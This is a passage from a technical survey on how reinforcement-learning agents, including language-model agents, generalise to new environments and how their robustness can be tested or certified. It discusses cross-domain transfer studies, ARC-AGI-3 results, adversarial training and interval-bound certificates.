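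| Value during training | Agent receives the value? | Pole balancing | Walking | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in each episode | Yes | 429 | 31 | −86 |
| Fixed in each episode | No | 410 | 92 | 104 |
| Changing, best schedule | Yes | 468 | 151 | −35 |
| Changing, best schedule | No | 463 | 131 | 592 |

Extra information about the environment did not always help. In the walking task with fixed values, the agent that received the value scored only a third as much as the one that did not, although in principle it could have done at least as well by ignoring the input. Mráz and Biedenkapp suggest that it overfitted to the three load positions in its training set. Those three positions do little to determine how a network will respond to a fourth. The racing agents that received the value learned at first, but their performance later collapsed.

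The comparison between fixed and changing values is somewhat biased towards the changing ones, because the table shows only the best of many schedules, chosen by test score. This matters most for pole balancing, where the gains are modest. In car racing, the difference between 104 and 592 for agents without the extra input is probably too large for selection alone to explain, although it is based on five runs per condition.

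The combined averages also don't show where the improvement in pole balancing came from. Within the training range and on shorter poles, the two kinds of training gave similar results. On longer poles, the agents trained with fixed lengths typically did best about halfway through training and then got worse. Changing the length during training substantially limited that decline. A researcher who looked only at an average over all 16 test lengths could have missed this difference.

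Visiting more states, which helped agents in the Explore-Go experiments, is unlikely to explain why agents trained with changing values do better. Mráz and Biedenkapp divided the pole task's state space into 20,736 cells and counted how many each agent visited. The share was between 6.5% and 6.8% under every kind of training, with no significant difference. They conclude that the agents benefited from meeting the same states under a more varied sequence of pole lengths, but the count does not test this directly.

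## Do language-model agents carry their training over to new environments?

Reinforcement learning usually makes a language-model agent much better in the kind of environment where it trained, but changes its scores elsewhere by only a few points, sometimes for the worse. The evidence for this comes mostly from small models. Much larger models did very well on unfamiliar games in late 2026, but those results do not show which part of their training was responsible.

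### How a language model learns to act

A large language model first learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to a program such as a shop website. The model receives an instruction, such as a request for a red cotton shirt under a certain price, and a text description of the current page. It writes some reasoning and a command, and the program carries out the command and returns a new page. This repeats until the task ends and the program gives a reward. At every step the model receives the whole exchange so far, which serves as its memory of the episode.

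Several of the studies below train with an algorithm called GRPO. The agent attempts the same task $N$ times, and the algorithm compares the reward $R_i$ of each attempt with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}.$$

Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight fail, the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the task.

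Researchers in this field call the whole shop website one environment. In the stricter sense, each instruction selects a separate environment, because it is a context that determines the reward. *Domain* is a clearer word for the whole website. Moving to a new domain can change the commands, the form of the observations and the knowledge the agent needs, all at once.

### Large gains in one domain, small gains in others

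Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used five domains:

- WebShop, an online shop where the agent looks for a product that fits a description
- SearchQA, a set of questions to answer with a search engine
- TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from Minecraft
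- ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores
- BabyAI, a grid world where the agent moves around and handles objects.

They first tested generalisation within each domain. They labelled tasks easy or hard according to how well the 7B model did on them before training, then trained it on one kind and tested it on both. These are its scores on the hard tasks, out of 100:

| Domain | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
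|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, training on easy tasks alone produced more than 90% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. A difficult shopping request uses the same pages and commands as an easy one, so an agent that has learned to use the shop already has much of what it needs to handle the difficult one.

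Xi and colleagues then trained the model on all the tasks of one domain and tested it, with no further training, on the other four. The 7B model's scores were as follows:

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
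| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41 points in the domain where it was trained and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. Across both models, 28 of the 40 scores in other domains rose and 12 fell.

Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. This was one of the larger gains, and it is easy to explain because both domains involve searching. The untrained model tended to paste the entire instruction into the shop's search box. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and was better at picking out relevant information from long pages. But search skills did not always carry over. A model trained on ALFWorld repeated nearly identical searches in SearchQA until it failed.

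Training on BabyAI caused the largest loss, cutting the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid commands at every step. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on this list and became worse at reasoning over many steps, so it could not produce the right commands in WebShop, which provides no list. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because none of the other domains lists the valid commands either, yet the same agent improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld. For the 3B model, BabyAI training instead raised the WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 and cut the ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 4.5. Each score is an average over eight attempts per task, which does not account for how much results might vary between training runs.

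Training in a second domain worked much better than relying on transfer. When a 7B agent trained on WebShop was then trained on TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, and its WebShop score stayed almost unchanged at 86.3. The order of training also affected scores in domains the agent had not trained on. An agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft than one trained in the opposite order.

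### When training lowers scores elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got a more discouraging result with a similar design. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, in one domain and tested it in the others, using three random seeds for each experiment. The domains were WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a text simulation of a science laboratory. Success rates in the training domain rose by 20 to 61 percentage points, but 16 of the 18 scores in other domains fell.

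Liu and colleagues may disagree with Xi and colleagues partly because the two studies started from different models. Xi and colleagues began with the models as released. The released Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues prepared two starting models. The first had a short period of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The second also learned to imitate examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld.

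The model had therefore recently trained on some of the "unseen" domains. Sokoban training cut the first model's WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%, partly because the model forgot what it had just learned. Forgetting recent training cannot explain every drop, because further training in WebShop also cut the first model's score in ALFWorld, where it had not trained, from 25.8% to 10.8%.

Sokoban was the only domain missing from both models' preparation. Training in other domains slightly raised the first model's Sokoban score, from 12.5% to between 12.8% and 14.0%, but lowered the second's from 14.1% to between 9.0% and 12.0%. Liu and colleagues infer that imitation protects the domains it covers and makes others more vulnerable. The WebShop scores fit this pattern, falling by 56% for the first model and only 11% for the second after training on Sokoban.

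Liu and colleagues also asked which training domains do the least harm elsewhere. Training on Sokoban or SciWorld did less harm than training on WebShop or ALFWorld, so realism evidently did not explain the difference. They point to two other properties, the amount of text that describes each state and the length of the plans a task requires. The average description had 3,114 characters in Sokoban and 1,572 in ALFWorld. The evidence about planning is weaker because the average attempt was about as long in Sokoban (44.0 steps) as in ALFWorld (42.0), with a limit of 50. With only four domains, many other explanations would fit, and they call the pattern indicative, not conclusive.

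They tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that a wall is blue, to the observations in half of the training attempts. This resembles the data augmentation used for image-based agents. Combined scores in the other domains rose by 6% to 33%, depending on the training domain and starting model, but 14 of the 15 scores remained below those of the starting model. The extra text therefore reduced the harm without producing a general benefit. Letting the model reason step by step also helped preserve its scores in other domains, even where it did not improve them in the training domain.

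### A handful of domains is not a sample

An average over hand-picked domains depends heavily on the choice of domains. Every 7B agent that Xi and colleagues trained in other domains improved on BabyAI, by 10.6 points on average. Without BabyAI as a test domain, the 7B model's average gain would have been 1.7 points instead of 3.4. Testing more tasks in each domain would not remove this dependence, for the same reason that playing more episodes of five CoinRun levels reveals little about a sixth.

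Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, came closer to a proper sample. They collected 200 visual puzzles and games from earlier work, set 30 aside at random for testing, and never trained on those. Twenty of the 30 need only one answer, and ten require a series of actions. The agents were Qwen3-VL models, which accept images as well as text, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The 4B model scored as follows on the 30 test domains:

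| Training domains | Single-answer tasks | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 available | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 chosen at random within categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen by required abilities | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| The same 30, with help gradually withdrawn | 22.1 | 16.8 |

For the fourth row, Zhu and colleagues used a language model to list the abilities each domain requires. They then chose domains that covered the whole list with little overlap, and avoided pairs whose training updates pushed the network in opposite directions. In the last row, the agent also began with text aids, such as a written description of the image, which were gradually removed.

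Adding domains did not reliably help in this experiment, whereas adding levels in CoinRun did. One reason may be the fixed budget of 7,680 training samples, which allows about 45 samples for each of 170 domains but 256 for each of 30. CoinRun levels also share one set of rules, so practice on any level is useful for the others, while different puzzles can interfere with one another. On one set of domains presented as images, mixed training lowered average performance by 10.7% compared with training a separate model for each domain. When the researchers replaced the images with text, the drop was only 1.3%.

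With the best method, the 4B model gained about 8 points on single-answer tasks and 7 on multi-step tasks in the test domains, roughly a quarter to a third of its gains in the training domains. That is a larger share than Xi and colleagues found, but Zhu and colleagues had converted all 200 domains to a common format, so the interface for a new puzzle was not entirely new. The list of abilities also came from all 200 domains, including the 30 test domains, so the test domains had some influence on the choice of training domains.

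Because the 30 test domains were chosen at random from a pool of 200, their average score estimates performance across that pool, not across everything an agent might do on a computer. The estimate is also imprecise, since with 30 domains Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of error as wide as 25 points. Comparisons between agents tested on the same 30 domains are more precise.

### What can be new to a pretrained model?

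In studies of language-model agents, "unseen" usually means only that a domain was absent from the latest stage of training. Witty and colleagues could call an Amidar state new if no policy could reach it from the training start, but there is no equally definite test for a language model. Descriptions of BabyAI (2018), ALFWorld (2020) and WebShop (2022) had been public for years when the models in these studies were pretrained, and the 7B model scored 67 on BabyAI before Xi and colleagues trained it.

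Comparing scores before and after that stage partly solves the problem, because it subtracts what the model could already do. But scores could still rise for more than one reason. Training in one domain might teach the model a skill that it applies in another, or it might only teach the model to write commands in an acceptable form, which lets it use what it learned in pretraining.

*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) uses invented facts to rule out memorisation as the explanation for agents' performance in new environments. It trains agents to answer questions by searching a fictional universe, then tests them in new universes that share no facts with the first or with any pretraining document. The agents performed about as well in the new universes, including one ten times larger, as in training. The search tool and the kinds of question stayed the same, so the test covers new environments from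 the same generator but not new domains.

Another solution is to scramble the commands. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi et al., 2026) uses a game in which the agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The commands are A, B, C and D, and each new environment randomly assigns them to the four directions. The agent cannot tell from reading which of the 24 possible assignments applies. It attempts several tasks in the same environment and writes itself a note between them.

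Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use these notes well. Its success rate rose from 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The first task is harder because the agent must try the commands to learn what they do, as in Yamin and colleagues' corridor with swapped buttons. Chen and colleagues also report some transfer of this skill to other domains.

The studies therefore use "unseen" for very different things:

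| Study | Size of model | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 3B, 7B | Commands, observations and required knowledge |
| Liu and colleagues | 8B | The same, though preparation had covered some domains |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4B, 8B | The puzzle, in a familiar format |
| *PhantomEnvironments* | 3B and others | The facts |
| Chen and colleagues | 8B | The meaning of the commands |

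In the weakest sense, a "new environment" is a new arrangement of familiar things. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCo*, report better results in "unseen environments" from agents that share written memories, including a 32B model. In ALFWorld, these environments are household layouts that the agents had not yet visited, which Xi and colleagues would count as part of the training domain.

### Unfamiliar games in late 2026

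The models in the table above are all much smaller than the largest in use. The best evidence about larger models comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It has 135 games in public, semi-private and fully private sets, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people needed on their first attempt. A score of 100% means the agent finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

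The score depends on the *harness* as well as the model. The harness is the software that passes observations to the model, stores its notes and carries out its commands. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A "provider adapter" also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. These are scores on the semi-private games in July and September, and the scores that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports for December:

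| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, the best model scored about 0.5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra later turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. These results contradict any general claim that language-model agents fail in unfamiliar environments.

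Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect score to the harness, the software surrounding the model. The score was 37 points higher with that harness than with the standard one, but the model's 62.7% with the standard harness was already twice the best score from July. The contributions of model and harness are also hard to separate in principle. An agent that does not know the rules must experiment and remember what happened, as in the two-door room, so a harness that discards its reasoning removes part of what it needs. Most training keeps the harness fixed. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes varying it during training so that the agent learns to work with more than one.

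*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that uses an open language model and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests guesses about a game with short series of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and any reusable scripts in files. Its weights aren't trained on the test games, so whatever it learns about a game is in those files and its current conversation.

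As ARC Prize argues, keeping some games hidden prevents developers from memorising the solutions, but they can still practise on the public games or similar ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one. Zeng and colleagues raised the public score to 95% with a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program and check them against what happens in the game. They also reran games with low scores and kept the better result, so the 95% is not an average over single attempts.

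R&D World reports ARC Prize's caution that the games are bounded and deterministic. Determinism makes them easier in one respect than many real settings, because an agent that has seen an action's effect in a given state can rely on seeing it again, which it can't do on a website that changes from day to day. The designers made the games by hand, so a high average score does not estimate performance over a wider population of tasks.

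ARC-AGI-3 also cannot show whether reinforcement learning in particular domains enabled models to cope with new ones. The models in the table differ in size, pretraining and later training, and the companies do not publish a full list of the environments they trained them in. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to test one large model on hidden games before and after a known course of training. Xi and colleagues made a similar comparison, but with public domains and models of at most 7 billion parameters.

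## What would show that an agent is robust?

An average score can hide failures that would make a claim of robustness false. To support the claim, researchers must look for the changes in the stated set under which the agent performs worst, or prove that its performance doesn't fall below the stated level under any of them.

### What the claim must name

To be testable, a claim that an agent is robust must specify a set of changes and the level of performance the agent maintains under them. For example, we can test whether a robot walks at least 20 metres on every floor with a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.8, but not whether it is simply "robust". A weaker claim might cover only 99% of these floors. It would also have to specify a distribution over floors, because "99% of floors" has no meaning until we know how common each kind of floor is.

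A robustness guarantee needs a careful description of the set of environments it covers. Xu and colleagues explain that the uncertain part can be the agent's observations, its actions, the transition rule or the reward. The timing of the change also matters, because wind that responds to a robot's every step can do more harm than a steady wind of the same strength. The guarantee may concern the expected return in each environment or the return in every episode. A robot that falls in one run out of ten on every floor could satisfy the first kind of guarantee but not the second.

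The required level of performance has to be achievable in every environment tested. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) point out in *No Regrets* that methods which search for the environments where an agent's return is lowest often produce ones that no agent could solve. If a set of mazes includes one with no path to the goal, every agent has a worst-case success rate of zero. The tester can exclude such mazes, or measure the agent's *regret*, which is the best return obtainable in an environment minus the agent's own. Regret is fairer, but calculating it requires the best policy for each environment, which researchers seldom know.

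### How much random testing can show

Suppose an agent succeeds in all of 300 environments drawn at random. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Hoeffding's bound would give a weaker limit of 8%, because it does not use the fact that there were no failures.

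This is good evidence for a claim about 99% of the distribution, but not for a claim about every environment in it. If the agent always fails in one environment that has a probability of 0.1%, the chance that none of 300 draws includes it is $0.999^{300}$, or 74%.

| Environments tested, with no failures | Highest failure rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) | Chance of missing an environment with probability 0.1% |
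|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

An operator who runs the agent 10,000 times should expect to meet that environment about ten times. If the agent fails there only half the time, the chance that a test with one run per environment misses the problem rises to 86%. Random draws also can't reveal a failure in an environment that the generator never produces.

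Random testing can still support a formal guarantee about a fraction of environments. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) assume that the tester knows neither the distribution of environments nor the exact transition probabilities in any of them. They use data from each sampled environment to estimate a range for every transition probability. They then combine the uncertainty within and between environments into one guarantee that the policy will reach a stated level of performance in a new environment, except with a stated risk. The user can get a higher guaranteed level by accepting a higher risk. This is not robustness in the strict sense used here, because the guarantee allows performance to fall below that level in some environments.

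### Averages over the worst levels

Between the overall average and the single worst case lies the average over the worst few per cent, called the *conditional value at risk*. Rutherford and colleagues measure it as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels that have a solution.
2. Run the agent for 10 episodes on each level.
3. Select the $\alpha$% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again on those levels, and report its average success rate in the new runs.

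Step 4 corrects for bad luck. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every level will, by chance, fail at least four of its ten episodes on about 128 of the 10,000 levels. The worst 1% of levels will average about 58% success, although they are no harder than the rest. New runs on those same levels would average about 90%.

When levels do differ in difficulty, the corrected figure tends to be slightly too high, because some levels enter the worst 1% only through bad luck and displace harder levels on which the agent was lucky.

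Rutherford and colleagues used the measure to compare several ways of choosing training levels, and found differences in two environments that a comparison of averages would not have shown. Their own method, Sampling for Learnability, favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. In a simulated robot-navigation task, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, but agents trained with Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst levels for a wide range of values of $\alpha$. In a set of grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed levels, but Sampling for Learnability was again clearly better on the worst levels.

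The measure is still an average, so it can hide complete failure on some of the selected levels.

### Searching for the worst case

A tester can also search for the worst case, for example by training a second agent to make the first one fail. If the search finds an environment $M'$ in which the agent's expected return is 120, the worst-case return is at most 120, but it may be lower because the search may have missed a worse environment.

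A *certificate* is a proof that the return cannot fall below some floor $L$ anywhere in the set $\mathcal{U}$. The true worst case lies between the two results:

$$L \;\le\; \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} J_M(\pi) \;\le\; J_{M'}(\pi).$$

If the certified floor is 80 and the lowest return found is 120, we still do not know whether the agent will always get a return of at least 100. A better proof might raise the floor above 100, or a better search might find a return below 100.

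Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, built the search into training. They reasoned that an error in a simulator acts like an unexpected force. Extra friction, for instance, resembles a push against the direction of motion at the point of contact. They therefore trained two agents together. The protagonist learns a task such as walking, while the adversary applies forces to chosen points on the robot, such as its feet. The adversary's reward is the protagonist's with the sign reversed, so the protagonist's policy $\mu$ and the adversary's policy $\nu$ pursue opposite goals:

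$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\Big].$$

Here $a^1_t$ is the protagonist's action and $a^2_t$ the adversary's. Training alternates between the two, improving one while the other stays fixed. Pinto and colleagues had to limit the adversary's strength, because a strong enough adversary can always prevent success, and then the protagonist learns nothing.

The researchers trained 50 policies with an adversary for each of five simulated tasks, and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without one. With no disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy did somewhat better on two tasks and about the same on the other three. When the researchers changed the mass and friction of a hopping robot and a running one, the adversarially trained policies earned more reward in most combinations.

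Pinto and colleagues also froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it, which is a direct search for the worst case. The adversarially trained policies again did better. But they had trained against similar adversaries, and the test measures only how they coped with the disturbances the new adversary managed to learn.

### When one adversary is not enough

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, explain how training against a single adversary can go wrong. A robot learns to walk east while an adversary controls whether the wind blows from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on a north wind, the robot learns to lean north. It does well against that adversary, but may topple in a south wind or no wind.

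In their experiments, the adversary added an action to the agent's, up to a quarter of the agent's maximum. The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, then tested each agent against the adversaries from other runs. Agents trained against one adversary earned high returns against it and very low returns against the others, even though all the adversaries obeyed the same limits and so belonged to the same uncertainty set. The return researchers normally report at the end of training was therefore far above the worst case.

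Agents trained against three adversaries, with one picked at random for each episode, did well against the adversaries from other runs too. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that these adversaries may simply have been weaker. They therefore also tested the agents in simulations with high friction on some parts of the robot's body and low friction on others. The table gives average rewards over eight such tests and ten training runs:

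| Training | Hopping robot | Running robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random mass and friction | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Using several adversaries helped greatly on the hopping robot and slightly on the running one, but made almost no difference on the four-legged one. These scores are averages, so only the swaps between training runs give direct evidence about the worst case.

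The last row also shows that training in an environment does not guarantee good performance in it. On the running robot, training with random mass and friction gave the worst result, and the agent did badly even on the range of values it had trained on. It averaged 3,864 there, against 5,659 for an agent trained with neither random physics nor an adversary. It had learned to do well at low friction at the expense of its performance in other conditions. With a different range of friction values, the same method gave the best result.

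### A certificate, step by step

The certificates that researchers have developed for deep networks mostly cover small errors in what the agent observes. Take a DQN agent, which chooses the action with the highest estimated value. It receives two sensor readings, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, and its network computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2),$$
$$Q(\text{brake}) = h_1 + h_2, \qquad Q(\text{coast}) = h_1 - h_2.$$

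With exact readings, the values are 1.2 for braking and 0.4 for coasting, so the agent brakes. We want to prove that it would still brake if each reading were wrong by up to 0.05. The method, called *interval bound propagation*, has four steps:

1. Write down the range of values that each reading could take.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each hidden unit could have, given those ranges.
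3. Do the same for the value of each action, given the ranges of the hidden units.
4. Compare the lowest possible value of the chosen action with the highest possible value of every other action. If it is higher than all of them, no error within the limit can change the agent's choice.

| | Exact readings | Errors up to 0.05 | Errors up to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
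| $x_2$ | 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.35 |
| $h_1$ | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| $h_2$ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| $Q(\text{brake})$ | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| $Q(\text{coast})$ | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.0 |

For errors up to 0.05, the value of braking is at least 1.0 and the value of coasting is at most 0.6, so the proof succeeds. It fails for errors up to 0.15 because the ranges of possible values for the two actions overlap.

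In fact the agent would still brake. In this range the two formulas simplify to $2x_1$ for braking, which is at least 0.9, and $2x_2$ for coasting, which is at most 0.7. The method can't prove this because it treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they could reach their extremes independently, although both depend on the same readings. A failed proof is therefore no evidence that the agent would fail. In a large network, the bounds can become looser from layer to layer.

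So far the certificate covers one decision. If the environment is deterministic, a tester can extend it to the return by checking every decision in an undisturbed episode. If every decision passes, sensor errors within the limit cannot change the first action, so the agent reaches the same second state, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. The return is therefore the same under every sequence of errors within the limit. If a decision does not pass, the tester must follow every action that remains possible and take the lowest return among the branches. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of such decisions. The check also covers only the starting state from which it begins.

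### Certificates for the whole return

*CROP* (2021) sets out a way to bound the return directly, by adding random noise to the agent's observations. With the noise, the expected return cannot change abruptly when someone disturbs the observations a little further. Let $\tilde{J}$ be the expected return with the random noise alone, $K$ the fastest rate at which it can change, $H$ the number of steps, and $\varepsilon$ the largest disturbance at each step. The expected return is then at least

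$$\tilde{J} - K\,\varepsilon\sqrt{H}.$$

The factor $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ is the greatest possible Euclidean length of all the disturbances in an episode, joined into one vector. If returns lie between 0 and 1, with $\tilde{J} = 0.9$, $K = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, the floor is 0.7. It drops to 0.5 if the episode lasts 400 steps. If the episode stays at 100 steps but each disturbance can be five times as large, the floor falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The floor applies to the agent with the noise added, which may perform worse than the original.

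Two certificates with the same $\varepsilon$ can cover quite different sets of disturbances, because the definition of $\varepsilon$ varies. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also gives a lower bound on the expected return of an agent with added noise, but its $\varepsilon$ limits the disturbance over the whole episode. A whole-episode limit of 0.1 allows a disturbance of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, but it also allows a disturbance of 0.1 at one step, which a limit of 0.01 per step would exclude.

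*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) reports that making training more averse to risk raised the certified floor only up to a point. Beyond that, the floor fell because the policies became too conservative to earn much reward.

### Changes outside the certified set

A certificate against small errors in individual pixels doesn't cover other kinds of change. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tests whether Atari agents trained to resist such errors also cope with more natural changes to the image. The agents were trained with one of two methods. RADIAL uses interval bounds like those above and penalises the agent when the ranges for different actions overlap. SA-DDQN penalises the agent when a small disturbance could make a different action look best.

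Korkmaz changed the brightness and contrast, blurred the image, added compression artefacts, and rotated, shifted or tilted the picture slightly. The measure was the share of the achievable score that an agent lost:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\text{score without the change} - \text{score with the change}}{\text{score without the change} - \text{lowest possible score}}.$$

A direct comparison on two games gave mixed results. Rotating, shifting or tilting the image reduced every agent's score by at least 98%, regardless of training. Blurring the image in BankHeist reduced the SA-DDQN agent's score by 0.3%, but reduced the RADIAL agent's and the ordinary agent's scores by about 98% each. Korkmaz had chosen the strength of these changes in an earlier experiment, where they nearly always ruined the scores of ordinary agents, so the other agents had little room to do worse than ordinary ones.

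A second experiment, which varied the strength of the changes, supports Korkmaz's conclusion better. Raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 made an adversarially trained agent lose almost all of its score, while an ordinary agent lost almost nothing. Korkmaz found that ordinary agents also coped better with a wide range of changes in contrast, rotation and compression. One suggested explanation is that adversarial errors mostly add fine detail to an image, whereas brightness changes affect the whole image, so an agent that learns to resist one may become more sensitive to the other.

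Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training has made agents less robust, and that the field should reconsider how it defines robustness. A defender of the training methods could reply that they were claimed only to protect against small pixel errors, and that nothing in the experiments contradicts that claim. Such training also doesn't always do harm. In the relay experiments of Lan and colleagues, humanoid agents trained to withstand small observation errors failed somewhat less often than ordinary ones in unfamiliar postures. Training for one set of changes can evidently help or harm an agent facing other changes, so each further change needs its own test.

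### Which part of the interaction changed?

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks for testing robustness. The tester can disturb the state or reward the agent observes, the action it takes, or the environment itself. The disturbance may be random noise, an adversary's choice, or a change to the robot's body or surroundings, and it may occur at every step or only now and then.

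One standard test uses a simulated running robot trained with PPO, whose average return is 5,751 without disturbance. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its observations cuts the average return to 901, while adding it to its actions cuts the return to 3,790. Noise of the same numerical size may be a larger disturbance to one than to the other, so these results do not prove that the agent is generally more sensitive to noise in its observations.

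Gu and colleagues also had a language model choose the disturbances to a four-legged robot's observations. Return fell further than it did under random noise from the same range, so testing with random noise alone would have underestimated how badly the agent could do. But most of their results are average returns under a given disturbance, not worst cases.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a more systematic way to say what a test has covered. They write the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product of five factors:

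$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s').$$

Each factor corresponds to a component that can change: the initial states, how a state turns into an observation $o$, how the trained policy runs in practice, the transition rule, and the reward. The policy can change if, for example, engineers store its numbers with less precision to fit a small computer. Learning also changes the policy, but Wibowo and colleagues do not count that as a change of component.

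A full description also includes when the change happens, which may be between training and use, during continued learning, or both. Wibowo and colleagues separate these two questions from what a tester observes, such as unfamiliar states or a lower score, because observations alone may not identify the cause. In their example, a robot starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera shows a mirror image. The robot sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, although two components have changed.

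### Different changes favour different methods

To compare the components, Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard algorithms in a grid world of 30 by 30 squares, where the agent must reach a target and avoid ten obstacles. After 250 episodes they changed one component, and the agents went on learning for another 150 episodes. The table shows average success rates over five runs:

| Component | What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
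|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The last 50 episodes before the change | 95.8% | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Initial states | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | 55.3% | 72.4% | 59.3% |
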